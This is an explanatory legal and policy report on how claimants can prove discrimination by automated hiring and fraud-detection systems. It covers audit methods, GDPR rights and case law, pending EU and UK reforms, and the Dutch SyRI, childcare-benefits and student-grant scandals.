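Pooled data and the employer's own records are useful only if somebody knows which group each person belongs to. Applicants rarely state their ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation on a CV. The GDPR forbids organisations to process such data, or health data, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The ban does not cover sex or age, so the invented employer could compare men and women fairly easily but would need a special legal ground to compare ethnic groups. In the United States, mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and sex, while for most other loans federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask. These limits protect people from misuse of their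 data, but they also make discrimination harder to detect. A campaign group can collect this information more easily than an employer, because people who volunteer their results can volunteer their ethnicity too.

Researchers sometimes guess ethnicity from names or addresses instead, but the defendant could dispute every guess, and mistakes usually make a gap look smaller. If two equally large ethnic groups had true pass rates of 30% and 20%, and the guess were wrong for one person in five, whether or not they passed, the rates would appear to be 28% and 22%. The ratio between them would rise from 0.67 to 0.79, and the number of people needed to detect the gap would rise from 290 to about 810 per group.

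### Official statistics

Governments publish statistics on employment, income, education and health by sex and sometimes by ethnicity. Ilieva's *Handbook on Identifying and Using Equality Data in Legal Casework* (2024), a guide for European equality bodies, argues that such data are essential for judging discrimination cases in context and choosing which to bring.

Statistics about the whole population can't show what a particular tool does, and they become useful only once the claimant knows one of its criteria. If the invented employer admitted that its tool deducts points for career breaks, national figures on who takes career breaks could supply the rest of the prima facie case, without any data on its applicants. The Dutch life insurance case worked this way because Dazure's use of postcodes was public knowledge.

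Statistics on a company's own workforce come closer. Large American employers file a yearly report, the EEO-1, with the number of employees in each job category by sex, race and ethnicity. But the EEOC keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only totals. The reports also count employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate a pass rate. A company with few female employees may have had few female applicants. This source may also disappear, since the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the EEO-1 and the related reports.

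The European Commission found that most European governments and equality bodies still have difficulty collecting and publishing data on discrimination. It says member states must give victims easy access to the evidence they need, including statistics, and it plans a recommendation on equality data. That may provide context, but not the results of one company's software.

### Why outside results are easy to dispute

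Job sites usually forbid false information and fake accounts in their terms of service, so a tester may breach a contract with the first application. In the United States, researchers also feared prosecution under a federal computer-crime statute. Academics who wanted to test job sites with fictitious profiles went to court over it, and in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a judge held that merely breaking a website's terms is not a crime under that statute. Sites can still close the accounts or sue. Cen and colleagues list poor protection for researchers among the known obstacles to AI audits.

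Even without a legal threat, software can also stop a test. Many sites check email addresses, phone numbers and unusual traffic, and 580 applications for one vacancy from addresses that nobody else uses may look like spam. A tester can spread the applications over many vacancies, but these have different requirements and competing applicants, which adds noise. Kline, Rose and Walters averaged roughly 770 applications per company. That would be enough to detect a gap at one company as large as the invented employer's, but not a gap of one or two points.

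A slow test has a different problem, because the tool may change while the test is running. Gao and colleagues found that the gap varied between OpenAI's models. It was 2.12 points in favour of White names in GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.61 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and close to zero in GPT-5.4-mini. If a woman is rejected in March and the employer then updates the tool, the employer can say, perhaps truthfully, that a test from September is irrelevant to her rejection.

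Even perfect test results can fit several different models. The invented employer's 30% and 20% could come from points for an unbroken career, a penalty for women's clubs, or a rule based on first names. The law treats these differently, since the last is probably direct discrimination and the first is indirect discrimination, which the employer might justify. A tester can tell these models apart by changing one feature at a time, but features may interact, so the tester may also have to try combinations. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible CVs, and 20 make more than a million. As Cen and colleagues note, the number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and text and video have far more than 20.

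### Proving a better alternative from small models

An American claimant who has proved a gap may still have to prove, at the last step, that a less discriminatory alternative existed. Cen and colleagues examine how she could do this against a large AI model, starting with the obvious approach of building an alternative.

They imagine a claimant challenging a tool that screens written applications and video interviews. She tries to train a fairer model that works as well, but can't afford the computing power. She would also need training data like the vendor's, and the vendor says its data are a trade secret and handing them over would violate people's privacy. She asks for the model itself, so that she can adjust it, and gets the same answer. Finally, she looks for a mathematical way to work out which models are possible. Such methods exist for tables with a limited number of categories,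 but not for free text or video.

Cen and colleagues argue that the plaintiff only has to prove that a better model could exist, not produce it. Every model has a prediction error and a fairness gap, which they define as the difference between the two groups' average scores. If we plot error against gap for all the models a developer could have built, the best ones form a curve called the Pareto frontier, where nobody can reduce the gap without increasing the error. If the vendor's model lies on the curve, no equally accurate model has a smaller gap. If it lies well away from the curve, such a model was available, and the distance indicates how easily the vendor could have found it. Suppose the vendor's tool has a gap of 10 points, and the curve for models of its size reaches the same error at a gap of 4. Then the vendor could have passed, for example, 27% of men and 23% of women with no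 loss of accuracy.

Drawing the curve directly would mean training many large models, which is even more expensive than training one. The paper's main contribution is a formula for the curve that lets the claimant work from small models:

error = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + g(gap)

N is the number of parameters in the model (the values that training adjusts), D is the number of training examples, and g is an expression with three more constants. The shape of the curve, given by g, depends on the population, not the size of the model. A bigger model or more data moves the whole curve down by the same amount, which makes the extrapolation possible.

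The claimant trains a set of small models, each with a different penalty for the gap, so that they range from accurate but unequal to more equal but less accurate. She plots them, takes the lower edge of the points as the curve for small models, and finds the constants in the formula that best fit that curve. She then puts the vendor's N and D into the formula, which gives the curve for a model as large as the vendor's. The formula has seven constants, so in principle seven small models are enough.

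Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial examples with 20 features each. They trained three models at each of 100 different penalties, far more than seven. The theory assumes that group membership is unrelated to the other features, meaning there are no proxies. They dropped this assumption in the experiment, and the formula still fitted well, though not perfectly. But they varied only the size of the model, not the amount of data, and they used no real data. It is still unknown whether a curve fitted to small models predicts the behaviour of a commercial hiring system.

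Cen and colleagues describe their method as conservative, because the best small models that the claimant finds are never quite the best possible. But they suggest that, when several sets of constants fit the same points, she might choose a curve lying entirely below the points. The vendor's expert would also attack this choice, because a lower curve helps the claimant by making the vendor's model look further from the best available.

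The method can also favour the defendant. The claimant normally has to accept the performance measure the employer used to justify the tool. If that measure is agreement with biased past hiring decisions, a fairer model will look less accurate than it is.

The method doesn't work entirely from outside either, because the claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of N and D. Cen and colleagues reason that both sides will already have the test data by this stage, but the rest must come from the defendant, by court order if necessary. This is less than claimants have asked for in past cases. Cen and colleagues hope that a court that doesn't accept the curve as proof will at least treat it as a reason to order further access.

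A claimant could avoid the mathematics by pointing to a rival product that is less discriminatory and just as effective. Cen and colleagues mention this option but don't assume that such a product exists. Audits that compare many models could help find one. An employer whose tool ran on a model with a large gap would have to explain why it hadn't used GPT-5.4-mini, which showed no significant gap in the test by Gao and colleagues. But that test measured only whom the models favoured. After Webster's results, a court would want evidence that the more equal tool can also identify qualified applicants.

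## Can data protection rights supply the missing evidence?

Data protection law lets people get information from the deployer itself. Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation what data it holds about them, free of charge and without going to court or giving a reason. Since 2023 the EU's highest court has twice strengthened this right for people scored by software. But the right only gives people information about themselves, and detecting indirect discrimination requires comparing results across groups.

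### What a rejected applicant can ask for

Suppose the woman rejected by the invented employer sends it a request under Article 15 of the GDPR. The employer normally has a month to answer. It must confirm whether it holds data about her and give her a copy, which should include the score the tool gave her.

Article 15(1)(h) goes further for some automated decisions. The employer must tell her that it makes such decisions, what their likely consequences are for her, and "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require it to give her the same information without being asked when it obtains her data, so in principle she should have learned about the tool when she applied. But Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most people ignore privacy notices, though journalists, researchers and regulators may still learn something from them.

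These extra duties apply to decisions covered by Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's examples are recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit applications. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the result.

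The hypothetical employer's rejections seem to fall under Article 22, because the recruiter never sees the 7,500 people the tool turns away. The employer might invoke the contract exception. In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that a firm with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift them. Even if the exception applies, the applicant keeps her right to information and to human review.

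Two other provisions apply whether or not a human took part in the decision. Article 5 requires organisations to process personal data fairly and to be able to demonstrate that they do. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, connects fairness with discrimination by saying that organisations should prevent discriminatory effects based on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other grounds. Its list leaves out sex and age, and a recital is not binding in itself.

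Article 35 requires an organisation to assess the impact of high-risk processing before it starts. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, this covers many systems that make decisions about people, and the assessment must consider the risk of discrimination. The assessment is therefore one of the few documents in which the employer might already have compared men and women. But the GDPR doesn't oblige the employer to publish it, and Article 15 doesn't entitle the applicant to a copy, though a data protection authority can demand one.

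### When a score counts as a decision

Companies that calculate scores used to argue that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions didn't apply to them, because somebody else made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, largely ended that argument. A lender had refused the claimant a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not reveal the factors or their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also said that its business customers made the actual decisions.

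OQ appealed after the regulator in Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The Court read the word "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. The calculation was automatic. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low, so the score also had a significant effect.

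The Court of Justice of the EU therefore held that a score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, OQ could be left without an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

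Under the ruling, a hiring vendor that scores applicants on its own account may owe them an explanation if employers nearly always follow the scores. Many vendors will say they only run the tool on the employer's instructions, and if that is true, the duties stay with the employer. It is also unclear how closely a company must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but the court did not say whether a recruiter who follows the score 70% of the time also meets the test.

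### The right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but the agency told her nothing more, and the Viennese authority responsible for enforcing the judgment declined to act. CK went to court again, and that court asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to know.

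The Court answered that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and why it produced their result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. It can't use the system's complexity as an excuse, or just send her the algorithm, which most people couldn't understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

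Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

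This is a limited improvement for claimants. The regulator or judge may see everything and still release only part of it, so a claimant may have to argue about material she has never seen. Judges may also need technical help to weigh the interests. The Vienna court had to appoint an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet should tell CK.

### What one person's explanation leaves out

Suppose the invented employer's tool passes applicants with 60 points, and our applicant scored 55. Her career break lowered her score by 8 points, and a professional certificate she lacks would have added 6. She would have passed without the deduction or with the certificate. The employer can truthfully tell her that she would have passed with the certificate. That answer may not satisfy the duty to explain the principles it actually applied, but she has no easy way of knowing that the employer left out the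 career break.

If the employer's explanation does mention the career break, national statistics could supply the rest of her prima facie case. This is how the GDPR can best help with a discrimination claim, but it works only when official statistics cover the criterion. If the employer instead explained that her CV resembled those of less successful employees, she would be no closer to a prima facie case.

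An explanation of one woman's result will not show that the tool passes 30% of men and 20% of women. The expert in CK's case came close to asking for that kind of comparison. The expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. A similar list that also gave each person's sex would provide most of the evidence a discrimination claimant needs. The Court of Justice of the EU neither adopted nor rejected the idea. It said only that if the information owed to CK includes other people's data, the regulator or court must weigh the competing rights and interests.

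Applicants can also pool their answers, which would give them scores as well as results. If men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, pass rates of 30% for men and 20% for women imply that the average woman scores about 0.32 standard deviations below the average man. A campaign group would need roughly 160 people of each sex to detect that difference, compared with 290 if it knew only who had passed. The people who volunteer their scores might still not be representative of all applicants.

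Even full answers to every request would leave part of the system undisclosed. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that data protection law covers only personal data, and a predictive model isn't about any identifiable person until someone applies it to one.

### The human who takes a decision outside Article 22

Deployers can often avoid the duty to explain by involving an employee. In a case brought by a customer whose accounts the Dutch bank Bunq had blocked, the District Court of The Hague found no automated decision under Article 22 because the bank's employees had acted on the software's alert. Bunq therefore didn't have to tell him how it had assigned his risk profile or how its transaction screening worked.

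This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in SCHUFA, where a human at the bank could also have ignored the score. The facts may explain the difference, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score nearly always led to a refusal. To make the same argument, Bunq's customer would have needed to know how often Bunq's staff blocked an account after an alert, and only Bunq has that figure.

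An employer could easily arrange the same defence. If the recruiter spent ten seconds on each of the invented employer's 7,500 rejected applications, the job would take about 21 hours. Under the 2018 guidelines, a token gesture isn't enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Some judges check this. According to Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a court sided with three Uber drivers over their deactivated accounts because the company couldn't show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software. But a rejected applicant can't see what the recruiter did, so she may not know there is anything to contest.

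The gap is large because systems that only assist human decisions are very common (Xenidis, 2025, *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*). A revised Council of Europe convention on data protection gives people a broader right to know the reasoning behind data processing whose results an organisation applies to them, even when software does not decide alone. Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, argues that the separate right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act may also be easier for job applicants to use than Article 22, although neither guarantees disclosure.

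Even when a human is involved in the decision, the applicant can ask for a copy of her data, including the score, because that part of Article 15 applies to all personal data. The organisation only avoids the duty to explain the score.

### What claimants gain and lose

The GDPR's accountability rule partly makes up for the evidence claimants can't see. An organisation must be able to show that it handles data lawfully and fairly, whereas a discrimination claimant has to produce a prima facie case first. A data protection authority can also enter an organisation's premises, order access to its computers and compare the results for different groups, none of which an applicant can do. Breaches of Articles 5, 15 and 22 can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

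These advantages depend on regulators that have the time and the will to investigate. Zuiderveen Borgesius described Europe's data protection authorities in 2020 as overburdened, and the two leading cases each took years. OQ complained in October 2018, the regulator turned her down in June 2020, and the Court of Justice ruled on her case in December 2023. CK won a judgment in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in February 2025. A request may be free, but a disputed one can take longer than most job applicants or borrowers could wait.

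A person who wins an access case gets information, and one who wins under Article 22 may get a human to review the decision. Neither result establishes that the system treated women or an ethnic minority worse, so the next applicant from the same group has no finding to rely on. A regulator can treat discriminatory processing as a breach of the fairness rule in Article 5, as the Dutch authority did in the childcare benefits scandal, but individual claimants seldom have the evidence to bring such a case.

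Some scholars' concerns go beyond missing evidence. Hakkarainen objects that the GDPR turns discrimination into a "mechanical question about abusive data processing" and loses sight of the person behind the data. SCHUFA illustrates this. The Court mentioned discriminatory effects only when repeating the general warning in Recital 71, and didn't consider whether the agency's scores put any group at a disadvantage. Nobody had asked it to, which is part of the problem, because a claimant who argues only about access gives the judges no reason to consider discrimination.

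The two kinds of law can work together, though. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about automated checks on airline passengers' data, the Court of Justice raised the ban on discrimination even though the Belgian court that referred the case hadn't asked about it. It ruled that the criteria for picking out passengers must not disadvantage protected groups, even indirectly, and that passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work so that they can decide whether to sue. The objection is therefore much weaker when a claimant uses the GDPR to find out what happened and then sues for discrimination, as the law currently allows, than when a data protection case replaces the discrimination claim.

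### How new legislation would change the route

That sequence is now at risk in the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would change both the right of access and Article 22. The Commission says the package would simplify the rules and could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

The proposed change to access requests is more serious for discrimination claimants. Today a person's motive for requesting their data doesn't matter. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient who suspected his dentist of mistakes was entitled to a free first copy of his records, even though he was not asking for data protection reasons. The proposal would let organisations refuse or charge for some requests that they consider abusive. Turki reports that an employer could, for example, argue that a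 request is abusive because the worker is collecting evidence for an employment dispute. A rejected applicant who wants to know whether a tool discriminates is doing nearly the same thing. She could answer that her request does serve data protection, because discriminatory processing is unfair under Article 5. If the amendment passes, claimants may have to frame discrimination as a privacy harm to get the evidence at all.

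The Commission's version of Article 22 would also weaken the limits on automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, says it would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help the hypothetical employer defend its use of the tool. It matters less for evidence, because the proposal would keep the existing right to an explanation of automated decisions that the law permits.

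The European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to the unions, tested the proposal against four past workplace cases, including those in which Uber and Ola drivers won access to their data. According to Turki, the institute concluded that workers would find it harder to get similar results. This is a legal prediction by researchers with a clear interest in workers' rights, and courts might interpret the new wording narrowly. But the Commission didn't carry out a full impact assessment, so it has no detailed analysis of its own to compare with the institute's.

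The proposal has already changed during negotiations. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text from the member states that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. Under a later version, described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a proposed exemption from the duty to tell people how their data is used would not apply in employment. The notice this duty requires may be an applicant's only clue that an automated tool exists.

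The member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. The European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, and the current rules remain in force until the two institutions agree on a text. How the package will affect access requests is still undecided.

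The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition in Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone for most purposes if they inform people and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules now apply only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A British version of the invented employer could therefore reject women automatically without one of the old exceptions, because sex isn't sensitive data under the GDPR.

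The British reform restricts applicants' access to evidence less than the Commission's proposal would. It keeps the duty to explain, and it defines a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement", which should make a ten-second glance harder to defend as human review. The Act also limits access requests to what a reasonable and proportionate search can find, but it doesn't let an employer refuse a request because the applicant is thinking of suing. British courts may take SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet into account but aren't bound by them, because both rulings came after Brexit. How much a British applicant can learn about her score will therefore depend on whether judges follow those rulings.

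## What do SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show?

The Netherlands, the only country that named any cases to the European Commission, had two well-known affairs that people often confuse. Both involved software that selected people for fraud checks. The Ministry of Social Affairs ran SyRI, which campaign groups stopped in court before anyone had shown that it harmed a particular person. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority pushed tens of thousands of families into debt before any regulator or court found discrimination.

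### SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (system risk indication), grew out of older attempts to catch fraud by linking government files. In a project that began in 2005, officials compared the living arrangements declared by welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with their water use. A law that took effect in 2014 gave SyRI a legal basis and let the minister run it for municipalities, the tax authority, benefits agencies and the immigration service.

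The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how the system worked. Two or more public bodies asked the minister to run it for a joint project. A state agency merged their files under pseudonyms, and a risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs. One possible sign was a person claiming welfare as a single householder and a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. If someone's total reached a preset threshold, a unit of the labour inspectorate looked at the decrypted data, removed false alarms and decided who deserved investigation. The minister then sent a "risk report" on each of these people to the bodies that had asked, and nobody notified the people in the reports.

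A group of civil rights organisations and two writers sued the state in 2018, and a trade union confederation joined them. The judges agreed that fraud was a serious problem and did not object to risk profiles as such. But they found that the SyRI law failed to strike the fair balance between a measure's aim and its intrusiveness that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, requires. The law allowed the government to combine almost any kind of personal data without an independent check beforehand, and it gave no information about how the risk model worked. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

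The claimants also argued that SyRI discriminated. The government had run it in only five projects since 2015, all in what officials called problem districts. Suppose two districts have 2,000 households each, and 5% of the households in each district break the rules. If the government runs SyRI in only one district and catches half of the offenders there, it will record 50 cases in that district and none in the other, which will seem to confirm that it chose the right one. The judges did not think that choosing poor districts was always unlawful, but they saw a real risk that the model would link fraud to low social status or an immigrant background.

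The judges couldn't say whether the risk had materialised. To find out, they needed either the model's warning signs and points or a breakdown of flagged people by background, and they had neither. The law didn't list the signs, and the government gave only a few examples without explaining the evidence for them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020), the government refused at the hearing to disclose meaningful information about how SyRI drew its inferences. The inspectorate's human check didn't reassure the judges either, because the government kept that part of the selection secret too.

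The secrecy lost the government the case, but it also left the discrimination question unanswered. The judges only had to decide whether the law contained enough safeguards, and a secret model with no compensating checks was enough to show that it didn't. The Hague District Court refused the claimants' request for the risk models, saying that they could request them through a separate administrative procedure. The organisations therefore won without learning what the system had done. The court declared the two writers' claims inadmissible.

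### GALOP II

GALOP II, one of the five SyRI projects, looked for addresses where people might be claiming welfare they weren't entitled to. Inspectors visited a man's home after the system flagged him. He went to court, arguing that the government had selected him on discriminatory grounds, and his case reached the Central Appeals Tribunal, the country's highest court for social security. In 2009 and 2010, the tribunal had accepted matching government files to choose people for checks, and the government had cited those rulings in its defence of SyRI.

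This time the tribunal adopted the SyRI judges' findings about secrecy. It held that public authorities must not discriminate when they use risk profiles, and that it couldn't check whether they had discriminated here because nobody had explained how the system chose addresses. That left the man's suspicion unrefuted, and the tribunal ruled the home visits unlawful.

The tribunal had no more evidence about the model than the SyRI judges, but it held the missing evidence against the government on discrimination itself. Whether secrecy should have this effect more generally is a question about the burden of proof. The tribunal did not find that the system had discriminated, so other people whom GALOP II flagged can't learn from the ruling whether they were treated worse because of their origin, but they can use it to contest a visit. Unlike the woman rejected by the invented employer, the man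 knew that somebody had picked him out, because inspectors had come to his door, and he could ask why.

### What went wrong with childcare benefits

The Dutch government subsidises childcare for working parents, who pay the rest of the bill. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and settles up after the end of the year. In 2013 the press reported that a gang had used Bulgarians to claim Dutch benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded tougher checks.

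That year the tax authority began to score benefit applications with a self-learning risk model. Developers had trained it on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand and could stop payments during the review. They saw the score but not the reasons for it, so they had little basis for disputing it.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had no good reason to use this information. Foreign nationals who live legally in the Netherlands can be entitled to the benefit, so officials needed to check residence status, not citizenship. Officials also used nationality to search for organised fraud. In 2018 the tax authority still had records of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens' second nationality, which it should have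 deleted years earlier. The EU's equality directives don't cover nationality, but Dutch equal treatment law does. Nationality is also an obvious proxy for ethnic origin.

The model explains only part of the scandal. Some of the worst-treated families instead came to officials' attention through a special anti-fraud team that investigated childminding agencies. When the team suspected an agency, the tax authority stopped the benefits of its clients as a group, whether or not there was evidence against them. The best-known case, in 2014, affected about 300 families. Officials could have done this with a list of names and no algorithm.

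The recovery rules then turned small mistakes into large debts. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000. The parents can prove they paid €1,500 of their €2,000 share but not the rest, perhaps because they lost a receipt. The tax authority would have treated the family as having no right to the benefit and demanded the whole €10,000 rather than the missing €500, sometimes for several years at once. Parents whom officials accused of intent or gross negligence could not get a repayment plan based on what they could afford. Many lost their savings or their homes, and some lost custody of their children.

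About 70,000 parents have applied for compensation, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. These totals cover everyone who suffered from the harsh rules, including many Dutch families without an immigrant background, so they don't measure how many people suffered discrimination.

### Who exposed it

Parents and their lawyers were the first to challenge the tax authority. The lawyer Eva González Pérez fought it for years on behalf of families from the childminding agency that officials had targeted in 2014. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about public bodies, found that the authority had been disproportionately harsh on 232 of the families and called for compensation, but little happened in response.

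The affair became national news only after journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began reporting on it in 2018. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents and answers from ministers. In 2019 the journalists reported that the tax authority had looked at people's second nationality. The data protection authority investigated and, in July 2020, more than six years after the first families had lost their benefits, concluded that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

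Parliament held its own inquiry and published the report, *Ongekend onrecht* (unprecedented injustice), in December 2020. The committee blamed ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament, which had passed the harsh law, and the administrative courts, which had applied it. The government resigned the following month.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the equality body that had accepted the life insurer Dazure's postcode pricing, made the clearest finding on discrimination, but only late in the scandal. In 2022 it published a statistical inquiry that found the figures justified a presumption of discrimination. When victims then brought individual complaints, the institute concluded that the criteria for stopping and reclaiming their benefits had indirectly discriminated against them because of their foreign origin. Very few claimants have access to statistics of this quality,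 and these victims had them only because the scandal was already famous.

### What the courts did, and what the state paid

For years the courts made things worse, as the Council of State, the highest court for these benefits, approved the rule that parents must repay everything or nothing. The court's review of its own case law (Raad van State, 2021) examines this approach at its rulings of April 2014 and June 2016. The court changed course only in October 2019, when it held that the tax authority could consider proportionality. By then the affair had been in the news for a year. The court also faced accusations of discrimination in the month the review appeared, according to *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

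The parents' cases were mostly about receipts and repayments. Few parents knew that a model had scored their applications, so most had no reason to ask the judges about nationality. A court can hear hundreds of disputes about the results of a selection without being asked how officials made it.

The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines total €6.45 million, paid by one part of the state to another. Compensation will cost far more, because every recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000 and there are more than 40,000 of them. Minimum payments will therefore exceed €1.2 billion, before further damages, cancelled debts, payments to the children and the cost of running the scheme.

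### The student-grant checks

A third Dutch system ran throughout both affairs, so it is a fair test of whether the government had learned from them. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to find students who pretended to have moved out.

According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), the profile had only three criteria, which gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. Caseworkers then decided whom to visit, using further criteria such as the size of the home and whether the student lived with family. Officials had devised the profile at a workshop in 2010 and tested it on 80 addresses. Outside researchers examined it in 2024 and found no analysis linking the criteria to fraud. The developers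 had relied on experience and on whether the results seemed logical to them.

DUO reasoned that younger students and those at lower levels of education less often live away from home. Amnesty International goes too far in objecting that this is no indication at all of who abuses the grant. Suppose 1% of students who live with their parents falsely claim the larger grant. In a group of 1,000 where only 100 have moved out, nine of 109 claims will be false, or 8%. In a group of the same size where 600 have moved out, four of 604 will be, or less than 1%. DUO's hunch could have been right, but DUO never tested it or asked how it would affect students with an immigrant background.

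All three criteria correlated with origin. Students with a non-European migration background were more likely to get a high score, and the caseworkers' choices then widened the gap, so human review did not protect them.

DUO had plenty of warnings. The childcare scandal prompted questions inside the education ministry about race in risk models. Officials replied that there could be no discrimination because the profile used objective criteria and not race. They overlooked indirect discrimination, both then and in 2021, when they gave much the same answer after a request from parliament.

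Better evidence emerged by chance in 2020, when DUO emailed a student and 28 others without hiding their addresses. The student noticed that nearly all of them had surnames that didn't sound Dutch. People affected by such systems can rarely see who else is affected. The student's lawyer raised this pattern with DUO and then in court. DUO indignantly rejected the suggestion, and the judges did not examine the profile.

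Other courts did no better in cases against DUO, which penalised almost 10,000 students. Nearly 1,500 of them went to court. The courts faulted DUO in more than a quarter of these cases, but apparently no judge examined discrimination. Most of the lawyers Amnesty International interviewed hadn't known about the profile. In at least 11 cases, DUO did tell a district court about it. One court found it reasonable to treat vocational students as a higher risk, and another called the profile non-discriminatory without having seen its full list of criteria. In an early case, a district court ruled for a student because a risk profile was the only reason for the inspectors' visit. The Central Appeals Tribunal upheld the result in 2014 without commenting on that point. In 2022, a lawyer compared DUO's methods to the childcare scandal, but the court saw no bias.

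Better explanations might not have helped much. From 2022 DUO sent students a standard text about the profile that mentioned age and distance but left out the type of education, and students had no way of noticing the omission. The ministry later admitted that the description had been incomplete.

The system ended after journalists reported in June 2023 that the checks hit students with an immigrant background hardest. The minister suspended it that month and commissioned outside research, and in March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination. A court ruled on the question only after this apology. On 29 October 2024 the District Court of Overijssel, in the judgment that the European Commission cites, relied on the outside research to hold that DUO had selected a student unlawfully.

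The minister had argued that the selection didn't matter because the profile only decided whom to visit, and the decision to take away the grant rested on what the inspectors found. The court answered that the ban on discrimination would lose all force if the state could use evidence gathered through discriminatory selection. It excluded the evidence and annulled the decision.

The student in Overijssel therefore didn't have to show that a fair profile wouldn't have selected her, because the unlawful selection made the evidence that followed from it unusable. This remedy works only when software triggers an investigation, so it doesn't help a rejected job applicant, who has no evidence to exclude.

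It also affected far more than one student. In a letter that DUO published, the minister said he expected DUO's other decisions to fail in court for the same reason, and he reversed all the penalties since 2012. *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*, in the magazine LINDA., reported that he set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. That is about €6,000 each if all the money goes to them. DUO began the repayments in September 2025 and expects to finish in 2028.

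In a letter to parliament of 2 April, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), the Dutch Minister of Education, Culture and Science accepted that the state is liable for damages. DUO will offer €500 to about 12,000 people who had a home visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to about 10,000 who were penalised. People in the second group can refuse and try to prove a larger loss, but they then give up the fixed offer for good and may end up with less. The ministry expects to spend €80 million by 2030, about half of it on administration. The fixed offers come to about €26 million before interest, so running the scheme may well cost more than the offers. The minister also accepts that some money will go to students who did cheat, since the state can no longer rely on the evidence against them.

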